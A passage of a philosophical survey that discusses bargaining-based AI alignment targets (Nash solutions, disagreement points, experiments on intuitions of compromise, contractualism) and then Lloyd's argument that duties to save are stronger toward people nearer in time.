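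| B | 6.7 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 60/40 lottery between A and C | 6 | 4 | 5.2 |

A majority vote and the weighted average both select A. Now suppose the groups bargain, and that if they fail to agree, a lottery picks A with a 60 per cent chance and C with a 40 per cent chance. B is the only option that both groups prefer to the lottery, and each gains 0.7 from it, so the Nash bargaining solution selects B. If the groups can also agree on lotteries, and their sizes enter the formula as exponents, the solution is a lottery that picks B with about a 99.5 per cent chance and A with about a 0.5 per cent chance.

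Majority voting and averaging fail to select B for different reasons. A majority vote counts only each voter's first choice, so A would win even if B were worth 9.9 to everyone, whereas averaging would then select B. Any option that both groups prefer to the lottery has an average above 5.2, and averaging rejects it only when that average is below A's 6. A defender of averaging can reply that A is then better overall.

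That reply assumes that a point means the same to both groups. If each of the smaller group's points were equal to one and a half of the larger group's, the average would select B, and if each were equal to two, it would select C. The Nash solution would stay the same in both cases. A common unit is no more obvious for people with different moral views than it is for moral theories, so the need for one seems a stronger objection to averaging than its failure to select the compromise.

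An earlier experiment with trained agents also suggests that averaging is less vulnerable than voting. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), an agent divided between utilitarianism and deontology faced a trolley problem in which flipping a switch was the compromise between pushing someone and doing nothing. Under "Nash voting", which is different from the Nash bargaining solution, the agent always pushed or did nothing, because the theory with even slightly more credence determined the choice. Under an averaging method called variance voting, which puts the theories' evaluations on a standard scale before adding them up, the agent flipped the switch whenever the credences were fairly close. The agent did compromise under Nash voting when it was trained with an unknown adversary.

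A parliament could also settle on B if its members negotiated before voting, but they would need a reason to negotiate. If the larger group can outvote the smaller one, it expects 10 from A and gains nothing by compromising. In the illustration, B wins because the lottery gives the smaller group some protection.

### What a bargaining target has to specify

A bargaining target must specify the parties, a weight for each, a disagreement point and a solution. The obvious social counterpart of Property Rights Theory would make each moral view's share equal to the proportion of stakeholders who hold it, rather than to the credence in it. If the parties could not agree on an indivisible choice, a lottery weighted by those shares would settle it. The solution could be Position Maximin, as in Lloyd's 2022 paper, or the Nash solution, as in the Moral Marketplace Theory.

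The result depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is what happens if the groups fail to agree. If it is a majority vote, the larger group will accept only A. If it is the worst outcome for each group, worth 0 to both, the symmetric Nash solution is B with about a 6 per cent chance of C. If C is the existing practice and stays in place, the smaller group can block any change.

If the parties fail to agree on how to align an AI, the developer probably decides, whereas moral theories in one person's head have no such default. Using the developer's decision as the disagreement point would make the bargain realistic, but it would also give the developer most of the power. A lottery among the stakeholders is fairer, but the designers have to argue for its fairness, and people who disagree about morality may well disagree about that too.

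### Experiments on compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer the compromises that the Nash formula selects. Participants imagined a health department choosing between three proposals that would affect three equally large groups, and picked the "best compromise". Depending on the scenario, the proposals shortened waits or travel, lengthened lives or made visits cheaper.

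In one scenario with three groups, one proposal saves the first group $1 per visit and the other two $101 each, while another saves every group $51. The utilitarian sum favours the first proposal (203 against 153), but the Nash product, here the three savings multiplied together, favours the second (132,651 against 10,201).

Some participants also saw charts. One chart showed each proposal as an area, so the largest area marked the utilitarian choice. Another showed each proposal as a box whose volume was the Nash product. Each condition had 102 participants, who answered as follows when the two rules disagreed.

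| Charts shown | Chose the Nash option | Chose the utilitarian option |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 of 216 (76%) | 26 of 216 (12%) |
| Volume | 145 of 216 (67%) | 38 of 216 (18%) |
| Both | 158 of 216 (73%) | 24 of 216 (11%) |
| None | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) |

Guessing would give 33 per cent for each option. Participants preferred the Nash option most strongly when they saw the area chart, which should have favoured the utilitarian one, so the preference was not simply an effect of the charts. The results without charts are harder to interpret, because only 56 of 132 responses picked the proposal when both rules recommended the same one. Many participants may not have followed the numbers.

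These scenarios were also very alike. Each proposal could give a group only 1, 51 or 101. Ties aside, the two rules can then disagree only when one proposal gives the groups 101, 101 and 1, which has the higher sum, and the other gives every group 51, which has the higher product. A person who cared only about the worst-off group would choose the Nash option every time. But Moore and colleagues also ran a version, without charts, in which outcomes could take any value from 1 to 101, and they found the same trend. Participants also preferred the Nash product to a rule based only on the worst-off group, and to a sum with a penalty for inequality, at every penalty size for which the rules disagreed.

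So people seem to like this kind of compromise, at least in the United States, where all the participants lived. It is less clear that they would want it between moral views, because the groups in the experiment wanted cheaper or faster care and had no moral disagreement. The disagreement point was also an outcome of 1 for each group, not a lottery in which a rival view might win. The two rules may also rarely conflict in practice. Moore and colleagues found conflicts in 89 of 12,600 cases in data from the Moral Machine, a large survey about whom a driverless car should spare.

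Moore and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-4, a 2023 model, which favoured the Nash option even more strongly than people did. But in the simpler scenarios where both rules gave the same answer, GPT-4 did better than chance only if the prompt described how to calculate the Nash product.

Later experiments examined bargaining power. In *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral intuitions about resource divisions*, 887 participants judged the morally best way to split a fixed amount between two parties. They overwhelmingly favoured the party with the stronger position when the two were negotiating, but in a closely matched donation setting they instead favoured equality or redistribution. Five related experiments with 3,025 participants found that people judged the weaker party more harshly for asking the other side to do an unpleasant task, or for refusing to do it.

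A bargaining target may therefore seem fair only to people who already see the AI's decision as a negotiation. Someone who sees a public AI system as a shared service may expect it to help those with the least power, and the Nash solution does not do that when the disagreement point is unequal.

### Simulated agreements

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) also bases alignment on agreement. Contractualism holds that morality consists of what suitably placed people would agree to. Working out such an agreement for every decision would take too long, so Levine and colleagues propose that an AI approximate it with shortcuts and put in more effort when accuracy matters more.

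The most demanding method is virtual bargaining. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* includes a prompt for it, which requires a language model to list everyone involved and then simulate their negotiation. The model must assume that the bargainers have perfect information and unlimited time and want to maximise mutual benefit. It must also set aside all prior assumptions about rights and virtue.

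This last instruction makes the approach very different from Lloyd's. Lloyd wants a target that is sensitive to disagreement between moral views, whereas the virtual bargainers have interests but no moral views. Suppose someone objects on principle to an AI helping with assisted dying, although it will never affect them. They would have little to bargain with in the simulation. Lloyd's bargain would include their objection, provided they count as a stakeholder.

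Levine, Chater, Tenenbaum and Cushman defend a related theory of human moral thinking in a 2026 *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* article, published with 27 commentaries. In *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe asked people about two outcomes that bargaining theory counts as rational. Over 80 per cent judged the first immoral, and more people judged the second immoral than gave any other answer. Moore and colleagues had instead asked for the best compromise, and people may find an outcome reasonable as a compromise but still think it wrong.

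Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, point out that people often accept an outcome they would otherwise reject if the procedure was fair and gave them a voice. A simulated negotiation gives nobody a voice. Mullen and Bauman add that negotiators overestimate how fair their own positions are, and that a complete theory must address whether the existing distribution of power is just. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest building the framework around impartial deliberation instead. This would reduce the influence of bargaining power but also move the theory away from bargaining as Lloyd uses it.

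### Reasons to accept a compromise

Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, hold that AI should meet a higher standard, under which everyone affected by an AI's decisions has good reason to accept those decisions. They examine crowdsourced moral judgements, reinforcement learning from human feedback (in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers) and constitutional AI (in which developers train a model to follow written principles). They argue that all three fail to accommodate reasonable moral disagreement because the results are neither epistemically justified nor politically legitimate.

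Bargaining is better at making a choice legitimate than at showing that it is morally right. In the three-option example, the smaller group has a reason to accept B because it values B more than the lottery. That reason is weaker if the agreement was only simulated, and weaker still if the group never accepted the lottery as a fair fallback. But the fact that B is a compromise is no evidence that it is right. Each group ranks another option above B, so if either group's moral view is true, choosing B is a mistake.

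Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (2024), are more concerned with truth. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection shaped our moral beliefs for survival and reproduction, which gives us reason to doubt that they track moral facts. Dale and Saad use these arguments to motivate a parliamentary approach to alignment. A parliament might help because it does not rely entirely on one set of beliefs that may be distorted. Bargaining has the same advantage, but neither approach can correct a distortion that all the parties share.

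*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* takes the more sceptical view that no single system can be fair to everyone, and describes research in which different stakeholders set their own targets instead. Separate targets may suit a personal assistant, but they are harder to apply to a sentencing system or a weapon, where one decision affects everyone involved.

### Finding out what people think

A bargaining target requires numbers like those in the table, and people have reasons to misreport them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes research showing that averaging is open to strategic voting. If the smaller group in the example claimed that C was worth 16 to it, C's average would rise to 6.4 and C would win. Under the Nash solution, a group gains nothing by exaggerating all its values by the same factor, but it can still gain by misreporting some of them. For example, if the parties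 can agree on lotteries and the smaller group claims that B is worth only 4.1, the symmetric solution includes about a 4 per cent chance of C. This raises the result's true value to that group from 4.7 to about 4.9.

Simulating people's views avoids some of this lying but adds errors. *MoReBench* (2025) tested language models on moral dilemmas, including 150 examples that required reasoning within one of five ethical frameworks. The models favored some frameworks, including Bentham's utilitarianism and Kantian deontology. If newer models share this bias, a simulated negotiator for a virtue ethicist could make a weaker case than one for a utilitarian, regardless of the weight the rule gave each view.

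### Who takes part, and repugnant views

Baum and Slavkovik argue that combining people's judgements cannot replace moral reasoning, because someone must still decide who has standing, how to measure their views and which rule to use. These are moral choices that a technical procedure can hide, and Lloyd's target also requires such choices. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) distinguish approaches that take an AI's norms from moral experts or theories from approaches that let stakeholders decide, such as everyone the AI affects directly or indirectly. They warn that with a poor procedure, the second kind may be democratic in name only. Animals and future people are also affected but cannot negotiate, so somebody would have to decide who represents them and how much weight to give them.

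The opposite worry is about people who can negotiate but hold repugnant views. Such views have little influence on a morally uncertain person who has little credence in them. In a society, however, their weight depends on how many people hold them, and other people's better judgement doesn't reduce it.

Suppose 5 per cent of people want to persecute heretics severely. The other 95 per cent rate severe persecution at −1,000, mild persecution at 5 and no persecution at 10. The persecutors rate the three at 10, 1 and 0. If the two groups can't agree, a lottery weighted by their sizes chooses between severe persecution and none. That lottery is worth −40.5 to the majority and 0.5 to the persecutors. No persecution is worse for the persecutors than the lottery, so the bargaining rule excludes it. Only mild persecution is better than the lottery for both groups. The persecutors have gained influence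 because their favourite outcome is so terrible for everyone else.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that trouble of this kind affects any AI built to do what a group wants. One remedy is to change the disagreement point. If it were a society without persecution, the persecutors would get nothing. Another is to restrict which preferences count. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* discusses a negotiated target based on coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought more carefully. The paper proposes that a preference about a person should count only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or if that person approves of counting it.

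This rule would block the persecutors, but it would also exclude some preferences that seem legitimate. If Steve is a murderer, his victim's family may want him in prison for reasons unrelated to his well-being, and he is unlikely to approve. An exception for just punishment would help, but the parties may disagree about which punishments are just, and the persecutors believe theirs is just.

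## Whether duties are stronger to people nearer in time

Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, argues that the duty to save people is stronger the sooner they are in danger. In his opening thought experiment, Bunker, a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker can deactivate only one of two missiles. The first will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days. The second will destroy a town in seventy years, when 6,000 people will live there. Many people who have discussed the case with Lloyd think she should stop the first missile, although this saves 1,000 fewer lives.

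### Discounting for time alone

Economists routinely give future costs and benefits less weight, but often for reasons other than time itself. The Ramsey formula sets the discount rate for goods and services at

$$r=\delta+\eta g$$

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer. The rate of pure time preference, *δ*, is the rate at which well-being loses weight only because it comes later. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and *η* is 1, the discount rate is 2 per cent even when *δ* is zero, because later people will be richer and benefit less from extra consumption.

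Uncertainty is a different reason to discount, though economists sometimes include it in *δ*. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek cite Nicholas Stern, whose review of the economics of climate change set *δ* at 0.1 per cent a year solely to allow for the risk of human extinction. Parfit (1983) argues in *Energy policy and the further future* that any such adjustment should depend on how likely an event is, not when it happens. On this view, an improbable benefit next year deserves a larger discount than a nearly certain one in fifty years.

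Robust Temporalism holds that, even after all these adjustments, nearness in time "always and without exception" strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save. Other defences of discounting rely on something that usually accompanies distance in time. Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, appeals to kinship, since later generations are more distant relatives, and other philosophers appeal to the likelihood that later people will be better off. These reasons do not apply if a later person is closer kin or worse off, but on Lloyd's view nearness would still count in favour of the earlier person.

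Larger numbers or a concern for equality can outweigh the stronger duty to people nearer in time. But Robust Temporalism implies that people are sometimes required, not merely permitted, to save fewer people sooner rather than more people later. The relevant distance is the time between the choice and when it helps or harms someone.

### Intuitions and surveys

Critics who doubt that many people share the intuition about Bunker often cite a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, in which 64 per cent of respondents judged a death from pollution in 100 years to be as bad as one next year. Lloyd replies that this is a judgement about how bad the outcomes are, and that a person can have a stronger duty to prevent one of two equally bad outcomes. In the same survey, 80 per cent preferred saving 100 lives in each of three generations to saving 300 now and none later. Lloyd thinks this may show only that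 people also care about equality between generations.

Other answers in the survey support his view better. The median respondent thought that a programme would have to save 324 lives 100 years from now to match one that saves 100 this year. At a constant rate, that is a discount of about 1.2 per cent a year, more than the roughly 0.26 per cent needed to favour the smaller town in Bunker. In another question, 54 per cent preferred saving 100 lives now and 50 in 25 years to saving 55 now and 105 in 25 years, even though the second option would save ten more people in total.

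Lloyd calls this evidence limited, and there are other ways to explain it. Respondents may have doubted that a programme would really save lives a century later. Readers of Bunker may similarly be influenced by the possibility that other people will evacuate the larger town within the seventy years, even though the example rules this out. Most of the larger town's future residents have not been born yet, so the intuition could also reflect a priority for people who already exist.

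Some critics attribute the preference for people nearer in time to a failure of imagination. The economist Arthur Pigou thought that people neglect their own future because their "telescopic faculty" is defective, and experiments suggest that people do imagine their own future pleasures as less intense. Lloyd answers that 5,000 strangers today are no easier to picture than 6,000 strangers in seventy years, especially if the two groups live in very similar towns. He also cites a survey in which people who were more impatient about their own rewards discounted public benefits less, which makes it less likely that the two kinds of discounting have a common cause.

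### Nearness as a relationship

Simon Caney objects that the time at which a person lives, like their race or class, is the wrong kind of feature to affect what others owe them. Lloyd responds by treating nearness in time as a relation between people. Many philosophers accept special obligations, which are stronger duties to family, friends or compatriots. For example, a mother can save her own child first without thinking that other children matter less.

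To show that nearness could ground such obligations, Lloyd defines a person's region of moral concern as every place and time she could affect from where she is now, given the laws of nature. Causes cannot work backwards or travel faster than light, so the region lies in her future and widens as time goes on. His argument has four premises.

1. A person can have a duty to influence an event only if it lies in her region of moral concern. Nobody today has a duty to prevent the Second World War.
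2. The more two people's regions overlap, the more possible responsibilities they have in common.
3. The woman in the bunker now and the first town's residents in five days can all influence events over most of the next seventy years. The second town's residents, at the moment when they are in danger, can influence none of those events.
4. Having possible responsibilities in common is a relationship that strengthens the duty to save.

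Other things being equal, the woman therefore has a stronger duty to the first town. Greater distance in time always reduces the overlap, so nearness in time always adds to the strength of a duty.

The fourth premise is the weak one, because Lloyd offers no general account of which relationships create special obligations. He claims only that the argument shifts the burden of proof to his critics. Family and friendship usually involve affection, cooperation or a shared history, but two people can have almost the same region of moral concern without any of these. Mogensen considers the similar idea that living through the same historical moment creates a kind of solidarity, but concludes that the resulting reasons must be very weak.

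Beard and Kaczmarek support their objection with two cases. In the first, George and his ex-wife Jane no longer owe each other anything special, but both have duties to their children. A fire traps Jane and their daughter Judy, and George can save only one of them. If sharing actual duties strengthened the duty to save, George might have to save Jane, because he shares more duties with her than with Judy. Lloyd avoids this result by counting what people could influence instead of the duties they actually have. But in the second case, members of the present generation could have owned slaves and would then have owed them reparations, a duty that future people could not share. Beard and Kaczmarek find it absurd that this mere possibility should make living people owe one another more.

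Beard and Kaczmarek nonetheless agree with Lloyd that people should care more about present well-being. Their main explanation is that only people alive now can help those who need help now, whereas future people can also receive help from others in the future. They compare this to two collapsed mineshafts joined by a one-way tunnel. Miners in the first shaft should give priority to colleagues trapped there, because nobody from the second shaft can reach them. This is more persuasive than overlapping regions, but it seems to depend on whether later people will help. Beard and Kaczmarek leave open what follows if we were confident that they would not, so this explanation does not clearly support a priority "without exception".

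Lloyd's argument also covers fewer cases than his definition. Animals and other beings without moral agency have no duties, and therefore no region of moral concern, so the argument doesn't support discounting the duty to save them. Lloyd accepts this, and in his conclusion he restates the view as one about duties between moral agents.

### Distance in space

Gregory Kavka asked why location in time should matter morally if location in space does not. Lloyd's framework treats the two differently. If you can still save a person at a given time, you can already influence everything they could influence from then on. Two people in danger at the same time could influence regions of equal size, wherever they are, so each region overlaps equally with yours.

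Effects that never physically reach a person may be an exception. For example, some philosophers think that destroying an artist's work after her death makes her life go worse. Distance in space could matter for duties concerning such effects, but only slightly, because light travels so fast. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so the discount for a person there now would be smaller than for a next-door neighbour four seconds from now.

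### Duties that reverse as time passes

If people discount at a constant rate, the weight of a distant life shrinks towards zero. At 1.5 per cent a year, saving one person today would outweigh saving a billion people about 1,400 years from now. Lloyd thinks no distance in time could justify such a choice, so he argues that the weight must level off above zero. His framework also supports this, because a special obligation adds to a general duty to save lives, which does not depend on nearness.

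But only a constant rate guarantees that priorities will not reverse merely because time has passed. Suppose, as an illustration, that the weight of saving a life *t* years from now is

$$0.2+0.8\times 2^{-t/10}$$

An official can protect either 100 people from a disaster in year 30 or 150 people from a disaster in year 40. The strength of each duty is the number of people multiplied by a weight that starts at 1, falls to 0.6 after ten years and 0.4 after twenty, and never goes below 0.2.

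| Year of judgement | Saving 100 people in year 30 | Saving 150 people in year 40 | Stronger duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 × 0.30 = 30 | 150 × 0.25 = 37.5 | The 150 |
| 20 | 100 × 0.60 = 60 | 150 × 0.40 = 60 | Equal |
| 30 | 100 × 1.00 = 100 | 150 × 0.60 = 90 | The 100 |

The official should plan to save the 150, but after year 20 she should switch to the 100, even though she has learned nothing new. This could not happen with a constant discount rate, because waiting would multiply the strength of both duties by the same number. Stranger still, she has a reason in year 0 to restrict her later choice, for instance by locking the money away for the larger group. She has this reason even if she knows that she will always do what morality requires at the time.

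Lloyd admits that this looks odd, but argues that special obligations can have the same effect. He imagines a morally perfect man setting up a charitable foundation to fund a museum for the discoveries of his wife, an archaeologist. A reliable oracle tells him that she will die in a few decades and that he will then marry a cancer researcher. Once he remarries, he will have a strong reason to redirect the money to his second wife's research. But now he has a reason to write a charter that prevents this, or to promise his first wife never to do it. He may also have a reason to keep his options open, so the best choice could be to commit only some of the money.

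The example shows that reversals are not always a sign of confused morality, but it less clearly excuses the official. The man's duties change because he has a new wife, whereas only the date changes for the official. Lloyd can answer that nearness in time is itself a relationship, so the passing of time does change her relationship to each group, but this answer depends on his fourth premise.

A falling discount rate does help Lloyd answer an objection about drug prices. A health service could save more lives by waiting ten years for a drug's patent to expire. James Wilson argues that pure discounting could justify buying the drug now only if the rate were at least 3 per cent, which would make a benefit in 100 years worth less than 5 per cent of what it is worth today. Lloyd replies that the rate need not stay that high. In the illustration above, the weight falls by about 5 per cent a year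 over the first decade but never drops below 20 per cent.

### Kinship and the case for zero discounting

Mogensen also bases discounting on special obligations, but he uses kinship, which most people already regard as important. One of Parfit's two objections to discounting for kinship in *Reasons and Persons* was that special relationships make no difference to how wrong it is to inflict grave harm. Mogensen replies that diverting a runaway trolley onto your own child seems much harder to justify than diverting it onto a stranger. Lloyd likewise thinks that friendship strengthens the duty not to harm, but he leaves open whether that duty should have the same discount as the duty to save.

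Parfit also objected that a constant discount rate would eventually give our descendants less weight than strangers, which he thought we should never do. Mogensen agrees that the rate must fall, but denies that the resulting reversals are irrational for a society, because its members change over time. This defence suits governments but does not help a single person whose duties reverse within her own lifetime, a case that Lloyd's defence is meant to cover.

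Kinship also cannot explain the intuition about Bunker, since the woman may be unrelated to anyone in either town. Mogensen avoids this limitation for global decisions such as climate policy by taking the viewpoint of everyone now alive, for whom the next generation are children and later generations are more distant descendants. Lloyd's view is broader because it applies directly to individuals choosing between strangers, but it relies on a much less familiar relationship.

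In *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene argues that people should not discount their own future pleasures at all. Someone might prefer one cookie now to two tomorrow, yet prefer two cookies in eight days to one in seven. Many social scientists object only to the inconsistency, but Greene objects to the first preference itself, because the person accepts less pleasure overall for the arbitrary reason that it comes sooner. Greene adds that if any discounting is rational, there is little reason to insist on a constant rate. This supports Lloyd on consistency, but only if he can answer the charge that discounting is arbitrary.

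A preference about cookies differs from a duty to other people, and Greene (2024), in *Social bias, not time bias*, considers trade-offs between generations. Greene argues that people care less about future generations because they feel socially distant from them, and that social distance is also a better reason for discounting than time. Cleopatra would presumably have cared no more about a stranger in 1522 than about one in 2022. This example hardly weakens Lloyd's view, because his discount could have levelled off long before 1522. The larger challenge is that social closeness might explain the intuition in Bunker even if time has no importance of its own.

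### Priority for the far future

Longtermists such as Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that reducing the risk of human extinction can do far more good than helping people today, because so many people could live in the future. Lloyd tests this argument with a $3,500 donation, roughly what the Against Malaria Foundation needs to save one life. The lowest estimate he cites for reducing extinction risk from biotechnology is $0.10 per year of life, or $7 for a life of seventy years. At that price, the same donation would add 500 future lives in expectation. Lloyd grants, for the sake of argument, that creating a worthwhile life matters as much as saving one.

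Nearly all those lives would be very distant, so their weight would be close to the minimum the discount allows. If that minimum is more than slightly below 1/500, the donor should choose malaria. Lloyd finds a minimum that low reasonably plausible, because the duty to save one person tomorrow may well be stronger than the duty to save 500 people in a million years. The result depends on the cost estimate. At $100 per year of life, the highest figure in the same range, the donation adds only half a life, and the donor should choose malaria even without discounting.

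Mogensen finds it plausible that discounting for kinship should never reduce the weight of future people below 1/500. On that view, concern for a large enough future population could still require great sacrifices now. Lloyd's lower figure also creates a problem within his own theory. His discount stops at the strength of the general duty to save, which is the only duty his argument supports toward beings without moral agency, presumably including newborn babies. If that strength is 1/500, saving one adult stranger tomorrow matters as much as saving 500 newborn strangers, unless babies have some further claim that Lloyd does not describe.

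Beard and Kaczmarek argue that pure time preference does little to weaken the case for preventing extinction. It greatly reduces the importance of making a distant future slightly better, but losing the whole future would still be a very large loss. Lloyd instead compares reducing extinction risk with helping people today, using malaria as his example. Even in that comparison, his discount does not rule out giving priority to the far future. If the weight given to future lives levelled off at 1/1,000, a donation that added more than about 1,000 future lives in expectation would still outweigh saving one person now.
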